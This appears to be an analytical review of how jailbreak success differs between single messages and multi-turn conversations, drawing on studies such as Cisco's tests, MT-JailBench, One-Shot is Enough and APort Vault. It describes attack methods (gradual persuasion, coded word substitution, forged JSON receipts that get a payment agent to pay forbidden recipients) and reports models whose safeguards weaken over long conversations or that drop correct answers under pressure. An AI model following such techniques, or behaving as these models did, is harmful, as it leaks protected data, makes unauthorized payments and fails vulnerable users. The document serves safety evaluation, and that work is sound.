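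Conley and Chang reanalyzed stored results, using the labels that Cisco's testing system had already assigned to the replies. They leave the explanation of how automated and human judging were combined to that system's documentation. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Chang and colleagues say this double role keeps the assessment objective and consistent. It is hard to see how it makes the assessment objective, because a model that misunderstands what a harmful answer requires would make the same mistake in both roles. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness as an attacker probably made the multi-turn rates lower than a current model would achieve, while its errors as a judge could have moved them either way.

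Both studies tested bare models, without the shop's instructions or filters, which may help more in one format than in the other. For example, a filter that checks each message separately would catch many jailbreak templates but few of the harmless-looking steps in a gradual conversation. It would improve the shop's single-turn rate more than its multi-turn rate, so the single-turn rate would predict the multi-turn rate less well than it does for the bare model.

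Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits from results that make models look unsafe on their own. In its summary of the May study, Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model, and it says the findings help shape its AI Defense product. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a company inventing results to sell protection against conversational attacks would not have invented the Nova results. But Cisco drew the prompts from its own collection, so outsiders can't easily rerun the test, and so far we have only the company's word for the figures.

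### Scores from developers

Developers could settle some of these doubts by publishing single-turn and multi-turn rates for the same requests, scored by the same judge. For GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's documentation reports refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% in its jailbreak evaluation, or failure rates of about 2% to 4%. Chang and colleagues consider their results close to this, and their single-turn rate of 6.35% roughly is. Their multi-turn rate of 39.66% is ten to twenty times as high as OpenAI's failure rates. The two companies used different tests, so the true gap could be larger or smaller by an unknown amount, but a buyer who read only OpenAI's documentation would have had no warning of it.

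Conley and Chang propose that developers publish a multi-turn rate for each of the five strategies with every release, beside the single-turn rate. Developers should also report settings that affect safety, since Grok 4.1 Fast is about twice as vulnerable in conversation with reasoning off as with it on. By August 2026, Cisco's leaderboard had grown to more than 100 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it listed all of them for both formats. A correlation over that many models would be much more precise than one over 15, but it would still depend on the same prompts and judging.

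They also propose that, before deploying a model, organisations review it if its two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 closed models exceed this threshold, including all three Nova models, whose rates are lower in conversation. Claude Opus 4.5's rates differ by only 9 points, so it would not be reviewed, although its rate in conversation is five times its single-turn rate. The shop's owner most needs the rule when a chatbot has a clean single-turn result, but such a chatbot could have a multi-turn rate of 14% and pass without a review. About one attack in seven would then get the code word.

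## Does conversation itself help the attacker, or only the extra attempts?

An attacker who sends the shop's chatbot ten messages in one conversation has ten chances to succeed and ten replies to learn from. Under some scoring rules, the judge also has ten replies it could flag. Each of these factors could raise the multi-turn success rate even if the chatbot ignored the conversation history, so the gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates in studies such as Cisco's don't by themselves show that conversation weakens a model. How much a clean single-turn result is worth depends on what causes the gap.

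### Four explanations of the gap

Earlier messages may weaken the model's refusals. If the model has already written two pages of a story about a shop assistant, it may treat a request for the character's code word as the next line of the story. If this accounts for the gap, a clean single-turn test can't settle how risky conversations are, however many prompts it includes.

Alternatively, more messages may only give the attacker more tries. In that case, the attacker would do as well with ten new conversations as with one long one. The owner could then use the retry formula to turn a single-turn rate into a rate for conversations, so the clean result would be informative.

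The attacker may learn from the replies. A customer who sees that the chatbot objects to the word "code" can stop using it. His final message might have worked in a new conversation too. If so, worst-case success on single messages was high all along, and the testers' list lacked a message that a more thorough single-turn test could have found.

Finally, the multi-turn test may use a looser standard for success than the single-turn test. Part of the gap between their results would then come from the scoring, and the owner should discount the multi-turn figure.

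Published comparisons often mix the effect of conversation with the effect of extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time with single-turn attacks. It attributes the increase to feedback from the replies and to defences that wear down over a long exchange. But five independent tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time. Plain retries could achieve at most that rate, because some requests are harder than others and retries help less on those. Even so, the two figures don't show how much of the 51-point difference came from conversation.

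### The same words in one message or several

Researchers can isolate the effect of conversation history by keeping the attacker's words fixed and changing only how many messages they arrive in. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* with a word-substitution code. A program replaced the revealing words in a forbidden request with harmless ones, much as "build an interesting birdhouse" might stand for "write an academic paper". The single-turn format put the word list, the coded request and an instruction to decode and answer it in one message. The multi-turn format gave one word pair per message and the coded request last.

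This design rules out most other explanations. The researchers wrote every message in advance, so the attacker couldn't learn from the replies. Only the last message asked for anything forbidden, so there were no extra attempts. The researchers also labelled all the replies by hand under the same rules.

They tested 382 attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all since replaced by newer ones. The single-turn versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%, a difference of about a dozen cases. Individual models showed larger differences, in both directions. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as single messages.

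With about 48 cases per model, these percentages are based on few successes. The Claude figures could mean five and one out of twelve successful attacks, or ten and two out of 24. If the counts are five and one, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time even if the format made no difference. Each prompt also ran only once per format, so a prompt that works half the time could easily succeed in one and fail in the other by chance.

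Some models also failed to follow the code. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single-turn attacks and only 16.7% of the multi-turn ones, and a model that loses track of the word list can't give a harmful answer. Among attacks that the models understood, the success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for conversations. The gap was wider, 38.6% against 54.1%, when the attacker also asked for the reply in cipher. These rates don't compare identical texts, because the models understood different attacks in each format. But Gibbs and colleagues also looked at the attacks that a model had understood in both formats, and when only one format succeeded, it was usually the conversation. Conversation history alone therefore seems to have given the attacker a modest advantage, at least against models that could follow the code.

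The conversation history in this test was a list of word pairs. The model made no concessions in it and wrote no part of a forbidden answer, so the result provides little evidence about gradual persuasion. Gibbs and colleagues point out that attacks like Crescendo are hard to convert into a single message.

They also tested filters, which are separate language models that check the user's messages. A filter that checked messages one at a time had several chances to stop a split attack, because a flag on any message blocked the conversation. With GPT-4 as the checking model, the NeMo Guardrails filter let through 51.8% of the single-message attacks and none of the split ones. But it also flagged 96.1% of harmless coded conversations, so it was probably reacting to the odd format. The researchers' own filter, also built on GPT-4, let through 14.1% of the single-message attacks and none of the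 split ones, and it flagged only 2.1% of the harmless conversations. A shop with a filter like this could be safer in conversation than against single messages, even if the model without a filter is not.

### Conversations rewritten as one message

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from 537 successful jailbreak conversations that Li, Han and colleagues had collected from human testers who broke defences such as CYGNET. They put the attacker's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, without the model's replies. They used three templates: a bulleted list, a numbered list and Python code that contains the messages as a list. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with GPT-4o as the judge.

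| Model | Conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

The best of the three rewrites beat the conversation on every model, by 3.6 to 17.5 points, but this comparison gives the single-turn attacker three tries and the conversation one. Individually, the rewrites beat the conversation in six of twelve cases and lost in the other six, including all three on Llama. They averaged 78.5%, against 76.8% for the conversations, so a single message did about as well as the conversation it came from.

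This suggests that some single-turn tests come up clean because they lack the right prompts. If a model complies when the attacker's messages are listed in a single prompt, the worst-case success of single-turn attacks is already high, and a clean test lacked a prompt of this kind. The model's owner can fix the test by adding conversations rewritten as single prompts. However, Ha and colleagues did not test CYGNET or the other defences with near-clean scores, so we don't know whether the rewrites would have broken them.

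The prompts had an advantage over those an attacker would write from scratch, because people wrote the original messages while reading a model's replies, and the collection includes only conversations in which the attack succeeded. Conversation may therefore have been needed to find these prompts, even if it wasn't needed to deliver them. The replayed conversations also had a disadvantage, because their messages responded to a different model's replies.

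The outcome also depends on what counts as a success. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the table counts any score of at least 0.25 as a success. If only a perfect 1 counts, the individual templates did worse than the conversation in ten of the twelve cases. On GPT-4o-mini, the conversation got a perfect score 31.7% of the time, while the templates did so between 15.6% and 22.9% of the time. The single prompts may draw out some harmful content as often as the conversations but a complete answer less often, perhaps because one reply has to cover every message on the list.

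Some tactics need a real conversation. Telling the model to continue from its own refusal tended to lose its effect in a single prompt, where there is no refusal to continue from. Burying the request among irrelevant instructions tended to work better in a single prompt. Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, labeled 66.1% of the conversations as safe, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the single-prompt rewrites, depending on the template. Gibbs and colleagues found the opposite pattern with GPT-4 filters.

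### Reading the replies

Comparing the two SEMA attackers gives a rough measure of how much it helps to read the target's replies. The original SEMA writes all its messages before the conversation begins, while SEMA-Auto reads each reply before writing the next message. Feng and colleagues trained both separately against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the HarmBench requests, SEMA succeeded 45.8% of the time on average and SEMA-Auto 59.6%.

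The attacker that ignored the replies thus succeeded about three quarters as often as the one that read them. The remaining 14 points are only an estimate of what reading contributes, since the two programs also differ in how they learned. Although SEMA did not read replies during an attack, it had learned in training how the target model responds to many attacks, and it could build that knowledge into a fixed plan. A tester who wants a demanding single-turn test could train an attacker in the same way and limit it to one message.

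Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in MT-JailBench, where they split multi-turn attacks into parts and swapped them. Replacing the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with its counterparts from other attacks lowered the success rate substantially. Swapping the parts that revise failed messages or decide when to retry mattered less. The two strongest message writers, from Crescendo and an attack called X-Teaming, both read the conversation so far before writing each message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain their success, though they didn't test it separately.

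### Equal budgets and agreement among judges

The inventor of a multi-turn attack usually chooses how many retries it gets and which judge scores it. Zhang and colleagues ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under common conditions. In the generous setting, each attack kept its original configuration, with up to 50 exchanges. In the limited setting, each had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. Three judges also checked the results from the generous setting, and a success counted only if all three agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, in per cent.

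| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges agree | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Mean | 53.6 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 14.6 |

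The average fell from 53.6% to 14.6%, although GPT-5 and the list of requests stayed the same. The two attacks that had looked strongest dropped to third and last, while Crescendo rose from last to second. If a single-turn test of GPT-5 had given 5%, the multi-turn rate would have been about eleven times as high under the attacks' own conditions and about three times as high under the common conditions.

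Requiring the judges to agree lowered the scores more than limiting the number of exchanges did. For Foot-in-the-Door, it accounted for nearly the whole drop, because the attack's own judge gave it much higher scores than the others did. On the same outputs, Chain of Attack's judge reported less than half the success rate that Foot-in-the-Door's judge did, even though the two judges gave similar rates for most other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may overfit to it. But requiring three judges to agree also discards real successes that one of them missed, so the rates in the last column are probably too low.

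MT-JailBench shows how much of a reported multi-turn score can come from the budget and the judge, but it has no single-turn attacks, so it can't show how much of the remaining 14.6% depends on the conversation history. The 14.6% also isn't a ceiling for GPT-5. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying, the new attack succeeded 38.7% of the time under a controlled budget, as scored by only the strictest judge.

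How researchers select the test prompts can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues built MultiBreak by generating multi-turn attacks, trying them on several models and keeping those that succeeded often. They also rewrote borderline attacks and kept the ones that then worked. Two of the judges used for this selection, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, also judged the final benchmark, so an attack can survive both stages merely because the replies to it confuse those judges. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful if any of up to ten trials works. Its high success rates are useful for finding weaknesses, but a fair single-turn comparison would have to select its prompts just as aggressively and allow as many trials. Maple and colleagues also favoured prompts that had already worked when they built their single-turn benchmark, but they used a different rule, so the two averages aren't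 comparable.

### Final-turn and any-turn scoring

*Final-turn scoring* counts an attack as successful only if the last reply in the conversation is a success, while *any-turn scoring* counts it if any reply is. When both use the same judge's scores for the same replies, the any-turn success rate is always at least as high as the final-turn rate.

The choice between final-turn and any-turn scoring can decide whether a conversational attack looks weak or strong. Feng and colleagues report that GOAT, which always sends ten messages, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 5.0% of HarmBench conversations under final-turn scoring and 66.7% under any-turn scoring. Averaged over five models, its success rate rose from 17.6% to 63.0%. SEMA-Auto's average rose by less than seven points, because it tries to stop when it succeeds and so leaves fewer replies for the judge to count. Feng and colleagues note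 that any-turn scoring favours attackers that use more turns.

These figures probably don't all come from the same replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate for Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that splits a request into fragments, fell from 61.6% when only the final turn counted to 28.9% when a success on any turn counted. That can't happen if the judge scores the same complete conversations, because the any-turn count would include every final-turn success. Either the replies came from different runs, or some successes came after the tenth turn, where the any-turn count stopped.

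Any-turn scoring better reflects the harm to the shop, because if the chatbot reveals its code word in the fourth reply, the customer still has it even if the chatbot refuses in the tenth.

An attack with a built-in judge can benefit from any-turn scoring even when the test uses the final-turn rule, because it stops as soon as its judge accepts a reply, making that reply the final one. If the same judge then produces the published score, any reply it wrongly accepts counts as a success. Feng and colleagues warn that language-model judges can give varying verdicts even with their randomness setting at zero, so an attack can keep going until it gets a lenient verdict.

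In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the trained attacker TROJail used the HarmBench classifier as its built-in judge. It averaged 21.3% on requests from AdvBench, an older collection, where a different judge scored the results, and 40.4% on HarmBench, where the HarmBench classifier gave the final score. TROJail had trained on the AdvBench requests, so it should have done better on them. SEMA, which has no built-in judge, scored 74.5% on AdvBench and 67.4% on HarmBench. The two sets of requests may differ in other ways, but Feng and colleagues attribute TROJail's higher score on HarmBench to the shared judge.

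### Human attacks replayed on a payment agent

Uchibeke avoided the question of lenient judges in APort Vault by checking where the money went. The study used a public contest, set at a simulated bank, that ran from March to August 2026 and offered $6,500 in prizes. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions, where each session was one participant's attempt.

Uchibeke replayed these attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One version sent only the attacker's final message, and the other sent all the attacker's messages in order. An attack succeeded if the record of the agent's actions showed a completed payment to a forbidden recipient. The useful comparison is at Levels 2 to 4, where the agent could pay some recipients but not others. Level 1 allowed payments to anyone, and at Level 5 the instructions told the agent to try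 to pay.

With no external check on payments, replaying only the final message succeeded in 10 of 39,324 attempts (0.025%), while replaying the full conversation succeeded in 130 of 37,518 (0.35%), about 14 times as often. The successes break down by attack type as follows.

| Type of attack | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Text imitating structured data (JSON injection) | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
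| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| All other types | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

JSON injection accounts for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes. Without it, the totals are 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn. Chance could produce that difference, especially since several successes can come from one contestant. The multi-turn advantage was large for JSON injection and small or absent for the other attacks. Uchibeke concludes that a few similar attacks can produce a large average gap, and recommends reporting results by technique.

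Nearly all the successful JSON injections used a forged receipt, a message the attacker wrote to look like a passing result from the bank's own recipient check. Forged receipts appeared in 103 attacks from 8 sessions, all at Level 2. They led to 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 full-sequence replays and one in 532 final-message replays. Seven of the 14 models made at least one of these payments.

The forged receipt shows how history can matter without gradually wearing down the model's refusals, since the model acted as if a check had taken place. There were far fewer final-message replays of these attacks than full-sequence ones, presumably because the receipt was often in an earlier message. In that case the final-message version tests a different text from the full sequence, unlike the two formats of Gibbs and colleagues. Pasting the whole sequence into one message, as Ha and colleagues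 did, would include the receipt, and the attack might then work in a single turn. Uchibeke didn't run that version.

This is still the most direct warning in the study for anyone whose single-turn test came back clean. A tester who replayed only the final messages of the JSON injections would have recorded one success in 2,184 attempts, while the full sequences succeeded 5.1% of the time.

The forbidden payments were also concentrated in a few sessions. All 140 came from 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels, and ten sessions produced 90% of them. Each of the ten final messages that worked did so on only one model. Of the 73 attacks that worked as full sequences, 33 worked on only one model and none on more than five. Another inventive contestant could therefore have changed the ratio between the two formats considerably.

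With the external check on, Uchibeke's upper limit from the 790 sessions is 0.38% per session. Treating all 69,297 replays as independent would have given a limit of 0.0043% per replay. Neither limit applies to the models without the check, which did make forbidden payments.

Neither replay measures the best attack of its kind. The conversation replay wasn't adaptive. Contestants wrote each message in answer to what the live agent had said, and the message stayed the same even though the replayed model may have said something else. A live attacker could have done better against each model. The final-message replay used messages that people wrote to end a conversation, and someone with only one message would have written it differently.

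The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of extra attempts. A payment on any turn counted as a success, so a full sequence gave the agent several chances to make a mistake, while the final message alone gave it one. Each attack ran only once per model and format.

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the external check, and also designed, ran and analysed the study. This conflict of interest bears mainly on the comparison between agents with and without the check, where the result favours the company's product. The comparison between final messages and full sequences has less commercial value, and Uchibeke plays down the multi-turn effect, which a seller might have stressed. The outcomes come from transaction records, and others can recount them from the published data. Uchibeke also admits that a planned comparison of the automated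 judges with human labels was never completed, though the payment counts don't depend on it.

### A test that separates the explanations

The shop's testers could measure each explanation on their own chatbot with four versions of the same attack. In the first, the attacker sends one message. In the second, he sends ten messages written in advance, each in a new conversation. In the third, he again starts a new conversation for each of ten messages, but reads each reply before writing the next. In the fourth, he sends all ten in one conversation. The same judge scores every reply, and an attack succeeds if the judge marks any reply as a success.

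The increase in attack success from one message to ten prepared ones comes from the extra tries, and any further increase when the attacker reads the replies comes from learning. In that third version, the chatbot doesn't see the earlier messages, so any further increase from a single conversation comes from the chatbot seeing the history.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) already implements parts of this design. It gives multi-turn attackers one conversation of at most five turns and adjusts the single-turn attackers to send the target roughly as many messages. PAIR, one of the single-turn attackers, can query the target up to five times and refine its prompt after each reply, while the target never sees the earlier attempts. This roughly controls for the extra attempts and for what the attacker learns from the replies. But PAIR and the multi-turn attackers are different programs, so a difference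 between their scores would still combine the effect of conversation history with differences in attacker skill.

Chain of Attack makes a closer comparison as part of its normal operation. At each turn, it gets one reply from the target with the conversation history and one without, and measures how close each comes to the forbidden goal. It moves on only if the reply with the history is closer than both the reply without it and the reply from the previous turn. Records of these paired replies would show at which turn, and for which requests, the history started to help the attack.

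In the third version, the shop's testers would have to make sure that each message makes sense without the history. A message like "Now write the next part" would fail because the chatbot wouldn't know what it refers to, and the testers would then overestimate the effect of history on refusals. The attacker therefore needs to know what the chatbot can see in each version, and he needs as much practice with separate messages as with conversations.

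## Does the gap matter if most users are not attacking?

Suppose the shop's testers run all four versions of the attack and find that a customer who can hold a conversation gets the code word far more often than one who sends a single message. The owner could still reply that almost everyone who opens the chat window wants to know about delivery times. If only attackers can trigger a weakness, it does the shop no harm until an attacker turns up.

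### A limit that comes from the users

Let q be the share of conversations that are attacks, a the share of those attacks that succeed, and b the failure rate among all other conversations. The overall failure rate is

F = q × a + (1 − q) × b ≤ q + b,

because neither a nor 1 − q can exceed 1. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and ordinary conversations never go wrong, F is at most 0.01%, even if every attack works. Worst-case success can be 100% at the same time.

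This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on assumptions about per-turn safety, conversation histories or the testers' choice of prompts. It also limits how much the gap between the two formats can raise F. If attacks succeed 2% of the time as single messages and 90% of the time as conversations, F rises by 0.88 × q when every attacker switches from single messages to conversations. With q at 0.01%, that is less than 0.009 percentage points.

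However, the limit doesn't depend on the clean single-turn result, because a test made of hostile prompts measures neither q nor b. The test could tighten the limit only by showing that a is well below 1, which it can't do for attackers who hold conversations.

If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, one in 10,000 is an attack, and half the attacks succeed, there are 10,000 attacks and 5,000 failures a day, a failure rate of 0.005%. The table varies these invented numbers, still assuming that ordinary users never encounter a failure.

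| Case | Share of attacks | Attacks that succeed | Failures a day | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| Every attack succeeds | 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Much better safeguards | 0.01% | 5% | 500 | 0.0005% |
| A working prompt spreads online | 0.1% | 90% | 90,000 | 0.09% |

An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the starting case would find no failure about 95% of the time, even though the service gives 5,000 forbidden answers a day.

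### When one failure is enough

The rate is the right measure when each failure is tolerable on its own and the costs add up. If a chatbot occasionally swears at a customer or misquotes the returns policy, the owner can estimate what each failure costs, multiply by the expected number of failures, and compare the total with the cost of a better model. The owner can use the same calculation to convert a change in F into money.

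A secret is different because once one customer posts the code word, a second leak does no further damage. The owner therefore needs the probability of at least one failure over n conversations, which is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day and the same F of 0.005%, it can expect 1.5 leaks in a month and has about a 78% chance of at least one, so the low rate delays the first leak by only a few weeks on average.

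For some harms, a single success could outweigh everything else the service does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. It presents them as case studies, which suits harms on that scale, because it would not be reassuring to learn that help with a biological weapon made up a tiny fraction of all chats. With harm H from each success, the expected harm is n × q × a × H. If H is enormous, this product can be large even when q is small, so a matters again.

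### Can anyone measure q?

Developers publish figures about misuse in real traffic, but none of them is q. Some count the alarms of an automatic detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new system ran in the background on real traffic and flagged 0.05% of it, while the previous generation had a reported rate of 0.38%. The newer filter reads each reply together with the message that prompted it, so the lower rate doesn't mean that attackers became seven times rarer. The paper presents the lower rate as an improvement because a flag often means refusing an innocent user.

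A filter's flag rate can be far above or below the attack rate. If 0.01% of exchanges were attacks, and the filter caught them all but also flagged harmless exchanges making up another 0.04%, the flag rate would be 0.05% and only one flag in five would be an attack. The flag rate doesn't count attacks that the filter misses.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous six months. The page doesn't explain the nearly eightfold rise, which could reflect more misuse, better detection or mass sign-ups by the same few people. Not all the bans are for attacks, since the company also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. The count can't be turned into a rate without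 the total number of accounts and the number of conversations each one held.

How developers find violations also affects which ones they count. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations on the services that the EU law covers, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. An attacker who gets what he wants won't report it, so a successful attack goes uncounted if it also evades the detection systems. A skilled attacker who spreads his request over many harmless-looking messages is more likely than a clumsy one to succeed and avoid detection.

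Detection can also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. They were probably less likely than the public to attack, but with the filters off, a count of zero flags would not have been evidence about q.

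Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, come closer to measuring F itself. Working at OpenAI, they used about 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often five of the company's models misbehaved in real use. A language model judged the replies in 19 categories, such as violent wrongdoing, self-harm and lying about tools. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. In a sample of 200,000, a judge that recognised every failure would find about ten in the invented example, but if it also wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would add twenty false positives.

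Outsiders generally can't see production data, so Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They took about 100,000 of these, had each newer model write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in production. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but it is a poor basis for an upper limit, since the range that covers 95% of the predictions extends to a factor of about eleven. The attackers in WildChat also wrote their messages to older models and can't adapt to a new one, so the method probably understates how often adaptive attacks succeed.

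Anthropic has tried another way to let outsiders study how people use its models. In a 2026 pilot, it analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and as many from its coding tool for the evaluation group METR. The pilot left out customers who use the programming interface, which a shop would use to connect its chatbot and an attacker would normally use to run an automated attack.

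The shop's owner could estimate q by reading his logs. If he read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no attacks, he could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that q is below 0.01%. This works only if he can recognise attacks, and the first half of a gradual attack looks like small talk.

### What counts as an attack, and who decides to try one

The size of q also depends on the definition. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. About a quarter had tried, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information.

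This is a share of people who have ever tried, so it can't be put into the formula. If each of those people made one attempt in every 1,000 conversations and nobody else made any, q would be 0.025%. If they made one in every 20, q would be 1.25%. Many of these attempts would be harmless, and an owner who counts only serious attackers gets a much smaller q. The owner then has to count curious customers as ordinary ones and include their successes in b. The total F is the same however the owner divides the two groups.

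Some users also pass on attacks without knowing it. Grosse and Ebert asked about files and text that users had not created themselves, because a document can contain hidden instructions to the model. A customer who uploads such a document has no hostile intent, but the conversation still counts toward q.

Even a perfect measurement would describe only one period. The inequality F ≤ q + b always holds for the current q, but last month's q doesn't limit next month's, because attackers choose their targets. They lose interest in a chatbot that resists every attempt and tell each other on forums about one that gives in. So q tends to rise with a, which means the model's weakness affects the bound even though a doesn't appear in it. In the table's last row, attacks became ten times as common because they had started to work.

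The argument from a small q is strongest for a service with known, accountable users. An internal assistant for forty accountants who log in under their own names may well have a stable q near zero. The operator of a public chat window with no login has little control over q and can't assume it will stay small.

### Long conversations without an attacker

The limit q + b is only as good as b. The imaginary chatbot that refuses the first message and reveals the code word after the second would have a small q in any shop, but it would reveal the word to every customer who sent a second message, even just to say thank you.

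Most ordinary conversations are short. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were only a greeting. Long conversations can still account for most failures if the safeguards weaken in them. In the invented service, if 1% of conversations were very long and 1% of those went wrong, there would be 10,000 failures a day, as many as if every attack succeeded.

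OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), written after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a user who is not trying to bypass the safeguards mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

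Such users are a small share of the total but a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, so the share is seven times higher when counted by user than by message. OpenAI called these initial estimates that may change materially. It accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and notes that when a condition affects only one in 10,000 people, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

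These shares show how many users need a safe reply, but b depends on how often those users don't get one. OpenAI reported only a relative change in that failure rate, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standard in real use. It also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate on them doesn't estimate b.

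OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the model can use for a limited time when there is a serious concern. The model may therefore already have relevant context when it reads the first message of a new conversation. The post describes recognizing risk that emerges over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, and limits the current work to self-harm and harm to others.

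### Which models get worse, and at what

Studies by outside researchers mostly measure wrong answers instead of forbidden ones. They are relevant to b if the owner counts bad advice as a failure. Otherwise, they only suggest how well a model maintains any behavior over many turns.

The clearest decline is on medical questions. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from medical exams and published case reports. In one format, the model saw all the options together. In the other, a conversation, it first chose between the right answer and one wrong one, and then a simulated user suggested the remaining wrong answers, one per turn. The model got credit only if it kept the right answer to the end. Accuracy was lower in the conversation for 14 of the 17 models on two of the question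 sets and for 16 on the third.

Guo and colleagues also tested a version with the right answer removed, in which the model should have held to "none of the above". On the questions from the American licensing exam, the average loss in this version was 32.4 percentage points, about twice the 16.4 points lost when there was a right answer to defend. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost only 2.3 points of accuracy on the case reports, which could be chance with 400 questions, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have called it stable. But it lost 29.5 points when it had to keep saying that none of the suggestions fitted.

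Part of these losses comes from the scoring rule, under which one slip loses credit for the whole conversation, as in any-turn scoring of jailbreaks. The simulated user is also unusual in that every new suggestion is wrong, though a worried patient who has been reading about symptoms online may be similar.

On contested science the pattern is mixed. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who expressed growing doubt. In single messages about climate, none of the models retreated from the scientific consensus, and Llama-3.1-8B asserted it more strongly as the user grew more sceptical. Over five turns of increasing pressure, Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections of myths hardened by 0.50. Qwen2.5-7B weakened overall,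 while Mistral-7B, which had ignored the user's doubts in single messages, became firmer. These results don't support a general rule that models weaken with every turn, though the models are old, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the conspiratorial claims in the last turn come close to an attack.

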